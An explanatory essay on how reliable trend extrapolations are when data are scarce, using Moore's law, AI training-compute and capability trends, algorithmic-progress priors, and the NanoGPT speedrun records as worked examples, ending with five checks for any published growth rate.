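A famous extrapolation from a short series worked well. In 1965, Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point showed the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, and that number was doubling every year. Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* projected that a chip could hold 65,000 components by 1975, about a thousand times as many as in 1965.

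The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that the number of components doubled nine times in those ten years. Moore had extended the trend for about twice as long as his data covered, and his forecast was too high by a factor of two. The formula above suggests that he did better than average, since a typical error would have been almost a factor of four with shocks as large as those in the later record of transistor costs.

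In 1975, Moore revised the rate, expecting the number of components to double about every two years by the end of the decade, as The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts. At that pace, the number grows 32-fold in a decade instead of a thousandfold. Moore's original line was off by only one doubling in its first ten years, with nine doublings instead of ten. Extending it through a second decade, at the slower rate of growth, would have made it too high by another factor of 32.

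Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth in components per chip into larger chips and denser components. He traced part of the density to finer lines, which had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. A forecaster who knows these causes can ask how much further each can go, which the five data points alone could not show.

The success of Moore's forecast is also weak evidence that five points are enough, because people remember his graph for having been right. Many others must have drawn lines through five points in 1965, and nobody has counted how many of those failed. Moore later said he had only wanted to show that the technology had a future and had not expected much precision.

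### Extrapolations of AI trends

OpenAI's 2018 trend for training compute held up much worse. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is almost 12× per year. Later studies with more models found growth of only 4× to 5× per year. Over five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 200,000-fold, while compute that doubles every six months (4× per year) grows a thousandfold.

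More recent models fell far below the old trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 16 times as much training compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and the fivefold gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. The old trend would have given about 300 times as much, and doubling every six months would have given 25 times. The old trend covered a 300,000-fold increase, so noise in individual compute estimates can hardly explain the difference. Growth that fast was probably possible because early training runs were cheap, which let developers multiply their spending for several years.

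METR's long-run trend, by contrast, underestimated progress. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, the longest horizon would have risen 2.4-fold over the next nine months. In the January 2026 note, METR puts the actual rise at about sixfold. The four-month doubling time that METR had tentatively seen in models since 2024 implied a rise of almost fivefold, so the short trend was much more accurate than the long one.

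This seems to contradict Farmer and Lafond's advice to use the longest record. Their advice assumes a constant underlying rate. If the rate has changed, older data pull the forecast towards a pace that no longer applies. But a forecaster in March 2025 had only about six models to tell a real change from a lucky run, and trusting every such run would often make forecasts worse.

The outcome is also less clear than the gap between 2.4-fold and sixfold suggests. A 2.4-fold rise would have given a model in Claude Opus 4.5's position a horizon of about two hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.5. METR notes that comparisons between models are more precise than the separate intervals imply, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. However, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the long tasks without measured human times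 are systematically too long or too short.

Ho and colleagues tested a forecast of general capability from the start of September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They chose that date because it was the hardest moment for such a forecast. They extended a straight line through the record-setting models up to then, which slightly underestimated capability over the following year.

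The miss looks much larger with Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, which start in 2023. Five models had set records on the ECI between then and September 2024. We can fit a line to all five, or only to the four from 2024, and forecast the score of GPT-5 in August 2025:

| Models in the fit | Points per year | Forecast for August 2025 | 95% interval | GPT-5's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, March 2023 – June 2024 | 2.3 | 131 | 124 to 139 | 150 |
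| Four, February – June 2024 | 11.5 | 143 | 141 to 145 | 150 |

Leaving out GPT-4 raises the forecast by 12 points, almost a year of progress at the recent rate. Both intervals miss the actual score. The second interval is only four points wide because four models happened to lie almost exactly on a line, and it is wrong by seven points.

The newer trend has passed a first test, though an easy one. Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set records up to 9 June 2026, and this line gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September. The test was easy because the forecast reached less than three months beyond the data. From the same June value, a line rising by 10 points a year would have given 164.3, and one rising by 20 points would have given 166.7. Both are within two points of the actual score, so the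 test is only weak evidence that 14 points a year is the right rate.

Ho and colleagues also extended their trend three years, to October 2028. They expect capability to rise by about 1.65 units, roughly three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is 11.5 times the lower, almost exactly the spread that the uncertainty in the slope (0.45 to 0.67 units a year) produces over three years. The interval therefore seems to leave out future shocks, changes in the rate, and error in the conversion from capability to time horizon. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and say it could fail if growth in compute slows or AI systems speed up research.

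### Scher's and Shah's forecasts for September 2026

Aaron Scher and Rohin Shah, who disagreed about Scher's estimates of catch-up progress, each made a forecast that other people could check. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They forecast the least training compute with which any model would have reached a score of 65 by 29 September 2026:

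| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Saving within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13× (4× to 63×) |

Scher's numbers follow from his overall estimate of 20× per year. Shah accepted Scher's data and choice of starting model without checking them, so the two forecasts are not independent.

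The date has passed, but the forecasts cannot be scored exactly because neither specified a version of the index. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, as Scher expected, so a score of 65 no longer means what it did in 2025. A proper test would require running the 2025 version on the small models of 2026 and knowing their training compute, which many developers do not publish.

The ECI allows a rough check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, both have an ECI score of 145.0, though both scores are uncertain by several points. The Qwen model uses about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, like the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took an estimated 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If Alibaba trained the new model on about as much data as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new model matched DeepSeek's score with a fifth of the compute.

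That result would be inside both intervals, though above both central forecasts. It is only an upper limit on the least compute used to reach that level, since another developer may have used less. It also depends on a guess about the amount of training data. With twice as much, the figure would be about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's.

Even an exact result would have been weak evidence for either forecast over the other. If the least compute had been 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Shah's central forecast, that result would have been only about 1.7 times as likely under his forecast as under Scher's. It also would not have ruled out a much lower rate. In the earlier example, an underlying rate of 3.2× per year could produce a one-year saving of up to 33×, so any result above about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, including both central forecasts, would be compatible with that rate.

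## What can make up for too few data points?

Waiting for more models takes years, and developers may never publish the compute figures that would make those models useful. In the meantime, researchers can start from what they know about similar fields, pool several data series, retrain old methods themselves, or study a task on which people keep setting new records.

### A prior from other fields

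Suppose a forecaster believes that software progresses at 0.5 orders of magnitude (3.2×) per year, give or take 0.3. A new study of a few models then finds 1.5 orders of magnitude (32×), give or take 0.6. Each margin here is one standard deviation, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. If the two sources are independent and their errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule weights each one by the inverse of its squared margin:

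combined rate = (0.5/0.3² + 1.5/0.6²) / (1/0.3² + 1/0.6²) = 0.70

combined margin = 1/√(1/0.3² + 1/0.6²) = 0.27

The forecaster should expect about 5× per year, with a 95% range of 1.5× to 17×. The prior gets four times as much weight as the study because its margin is half as wide. If the study's margin were 0.1, the combined estimate would be 25× per year, and the prior would hardly affect it.

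With little data, though, the choice of prior largely determines the answer. The table combines the same study with different priors:

| Prior (orders of magnitude per year) | Combined estimate | Yearly factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 32× | 2× to 470× |
| 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.91 ± 0.38 | 8× | 1.4× to 46× |
| 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.70 ± 0.27 | 5× | 1.5× to 17× |
| 0.15 ± 0.1 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 1.5× | 1.0× to 2.4× |

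The last prior is roughly what someone might take from older work on algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) surveyed logical satisfiability (SAT) problems, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In recent SAT competitions, solvers had improved by 5–15% per year. Some algorithms for mixed-integer programming had roughly doubled in speed every year. Overall, gains from better algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, algorithms contributed about 1.2× to 1.4× per year.

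Grace warns that people tend to report on problems where progress was fast. Studies that chose SAT problems after the fact found much faster progress than the competitions did, so a prior should give more weight to the competitions. But the 190,074 solving times in Grace's data come from only three competitions between 2007 and 2011.

A prior can also be out of date. Grace found that progress in machine learning, measured in percentage accuracy, had slowed steeply over recent decades, although some vision tasks had sped up. AI Impacts, which hosts a summary of the survey, says that nobody has updated these findings since 2013 and that machine learning has progressed faster since then. A forecaster who kept a narrow prior from the older fields would have dismissed much of the later evidence that image classifiers and language models were improving faster.

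If the field may have changed, the forecaster should widen the prior. Widening it from ±0.3 to ±0.5 raises the combined estimate in the example from 5× to 8× per year. No formula gives the right amount, so the forecaster has to judge it, preferably before seeing the new result.

The combined margin does not reflect how much the prior and the data disagree. If the study had found 3 orders of magnitude per year instead of 1.5, the combined estimate would be 1.0 with the same margin of 0.27, even though the study's own margin would make a rate that low very unlikely. When the conflict is this large, the forecaster should look for a mistake in one of the sources before averaging them.

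The prior must also come from different evidence than the new study. The 0.5 in the example is close to existing estimates for language models. If the new study uses many of the same models as those estimates, combining it with the prior counts those models twice and gives too narrow a range.

### Pooling several series

Another option is to average the rates from several capability levels or benchmarks. The earlier formula for two series extends to any number. With g equally precise series and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the average is worth

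g / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent series. Twelve independent series would cut the standard error by a factor of 3.5. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only 1.8 series and cut it by a factor of 1.4. However many more series the researcher adds, the total stays below 1/ρ, or two series in this case.

Slopes estimated at different capability levels have correlated errors because the same models appear at several levels. Suppose two series each contain six models and share four. Any error in the shared models' compute estimates affects both slopes. If the shared models have a typical spread of dates, the correlation between the slopes' errors is about two-thirds, so the two series together provide about as much information as 1.2 independent series. Scher's overlapping score levels have the same problem.

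Pooling benchmarks reduces only the error in capability scores. Suppose the noise is 0.3 orders of magnitude, with half its variance from the scores and half from compute estimates and luck. Averaging ten benchmarks with independent errors would reduce the noise to 0.22, and adding more could not reduce it below 0.21.

Pooling benchmarks helps most by lengthening the period the data cover. Ho and colleagues' Rosetta Stone paper did this by linking benchmarks from different years. A longer period makes the estimated rate more precise even if the number of models stays the same.

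A researcher could avoid shared models by pooling more distant fields, such as image classification and language modelling. The errors in their estimates would be more independent, but the fields may progress at different rates, in which case the average would be precise but would not describe either field.

### Training the old methods again

Researchers can also retrain models with old and new methods on the same data and count the operations. Unlike a comparison of published models, such an experiment gives exact compute figures, uses the same test for every model, and keeps a developer's unusual data or extra tuning from being mistaken for a better algorithm. In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in an essay for Epoch AI that experiments were the best way to improve the evidence on software progress.

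Experiments can also cover a long period quickly, because a team can train a ten-year-old design now. A survey of existing models can only use designs that someone trained at the right scale. In the earlier random-walk example, ten years of perfectly measured progress would give the underlying rate to within 0.19 orders of magnitude per year, compared with 0.42 for two years.

The researchers still have to decide which methods to include and how carefully to tune each one, as the re-tests of optimizers showed. They also have to repeat their runs, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. METR (2026) let AI agents try to improve the code for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it ran their final versions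 again. These agents had tried many variants and kept the ones that happened to run well. Agents built on the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

Searching for small gains takes many runs. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), the company Prime Intellect reported on two AI agents that spent two weeks improving the optimizer and a few other settings in a version of the speedrun. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. At $3.44 per hour, a 2024 rental price for the slightly older H100, the chips would have cost about $48,000.

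Measuring a known method takes fewer runs than searching for a new one, but the cost rises in proportion to the compute per run. Suppose a study compares ten methods with five settings each and repeats every run three times, for 150 runs in total. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $3.44 per hour, the price of the study depends on the scale as follows:

| Compute per run | Cost per run | Cost of 150 runs |
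|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | $2.40 | $360 |
| 10^21 FLOP | $2,400 | $360,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | $240,000 | $36 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $24 million | $3.6 billion |

Public experiments are small. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at about 10^18 FLOP. In his essay on software progress for Epoch AI, Ho attributes this to a shortage of compute. He would like to see the same work at larger scales, along with experiments that test data and post-training.

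Small experiments can overstate or understate a method's value at larger scale, as happened with the optimizers and the transformer. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has described many changes that look good only at small scale. By contrast, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and above.

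### Eighty-two records on one task

The NanoGPT speedrun is close to a continuous experiment. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) sets a fixed target of training a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, is at most 3.28. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. Contributors may change almost anything except the stream of training and test data. They must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target, unless their change only makes the same calculations run faster.

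The starting point in May 2024 was Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. By April 2026, contributors had set 82 records and cut the time to under a minute and a half, according to METR. In May, djdumpling (2026) submitted a time of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds. Establishing that improvement took ten runs because runs of the same code vary.

With so many records on one task, the rate should be easy to measure. Calculated from the dates and times of the records, it was:

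| Period | Training time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 45 to 2.93 minutes | 61× |
| February – July 2025 | 3.00 to 2.86 minutes | 1.1× |
| July – October 2025 | 2.86 to 2.35 minutes | 2.0× |
| October 2025 – May 2026 | 2.35 to 1.35 minutes | 2.5× to 2.9× |
| Whole period | 45 to 1.35 minutes | about 6× |

In January 2025, a forecaster would have had 21 records, far more than most studies of software progress have at any one capability level. Extending the average pace of those records to May 2026 would have predicted a training time of about one second, but the actual time was 81 seconds.

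When the contest started, entrants had a large backlog of existing research to draw on. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea, with an AI system's help. Most of the first 20 applied or adapted known techniques, and only one introduced a new idea, the Muon optimizer. A third of the later records used new ideas. The rate of 61× per year therefore mostly reflects how quickly a few enthusiasts could apply years of published work to one program.

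This also makes it unclear which period the gain belongs to. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, treats the speedrun as a record of what the field learned between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026. Over that period, the same roughly 30-fold gain is only 1.6× per year. He estimates that nearly all of it came from using fewer operations and that other improvements contributed a factor of 1.1, but he relied on AI tools to count the operations.

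Spread evenly over those seven years, the speedrun's gains imply a saving of 6.8× between 2019 and 2023, or 1.6× per year. Gundlach's own retraining experiments predict 2.85× for those four years, or 1.3× per year. The speedrun holds the training data fixed, and Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it would raise the rate to about 2.2× per year.

After the backlog ran out, the pace depended partly on how much people worked. METR estimates that a 1% speedup took about $200 of human labour before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. The later cost stayed fairly steady while the training time halved. These figures are rough because they rest on interviews with two contributors and an AI system's guesses about the rest. If they are right, progress may have been slow in early 2025 only because few people were trying. A yearly rate depends on both how hard improvements are to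 find and how much effort people put into finding them.

The records also add less information than their number suggests. By the earlier formula for progress in steps, the first 20 improvements give a relative error of 29% for the rate. The next 20 reduce it only to 27%, because they were much smaller. All 40 together are about as informative as 14 steps of equal size. Even this assumes that improvements kept arriving at the same underlying pace, which is hard to believe given the table.

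### From a small model to a large one

Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 both adopted Muon. The speedrun also has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters. In January 2025, Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, scaled up the methods from the small track and cut the larger model's training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a factor of 12. The small track had gained a factor of 15 by then. In an earlier test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with the methods of October 2024, matched a GPT-2 model of the same size on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's version. The same methods had sped up the small model by about 3.5 times.

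These tests still use far less compute than frontier training runs. The October 2025 record used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used more than 100 million times as much. Jordan expects some of the speedrun's methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores.

The short runs also exclude methods that might help a frontier developer. djdumpling tested several newer optimizers and found that they need more than the roughly 1,500 steps of a speedrun to warm up. The contest also fixes the data and has no post-training, so it can't measure two of the main ways developers have improved recent models. Its rate is good evidence about pre-training algorithms for small models, but for frontier models it is better used as one input to a prior, with a wide margin of error.

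### Checks for a published rate

Readers can apply five checks to any published rate, usually without the original data. The speedrun's average of about 6× per year serves as an example.

1. Count the independent points. Models that share a recipe, a developer or a compute estimate count for less than their number, and so do series that share models. The speedrun's first 41 records amount to about 14 equal steps.
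2. Find the span. A yearly rate from less than a year of data is already an extrapolation. The speedrun covers two years, but more than three-quarters of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came in the first eight months.
3. Remove the most influential point, as Scher did for each of his series. The first or last model is usually the one to try. Without Karpathy's 45-minute baseline, the speedrun's rate falls from about 6× to about 5× per year.
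4. Try another window. The speedrun's rate was 61× per year up to January 2025 and has been less than 2× since then.
5. Ask whether the researchers fixed the rule before they saw the result. The rule includes the capability level, the starting date and the version of the test, which Scher and Shah left open in their forecasts. The speedrun's target has not changed since the start, but the organisers changed how they time runs after record 21. They also let four records stand that probably missed the target slightly.

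The speedrun easily passes the third check but fails the fourth. Removing one record has little effect on the estimated rate when progress was faster or slower for a whole period, so a rate can pass a leave-one-out test and still predict the following year poorly.
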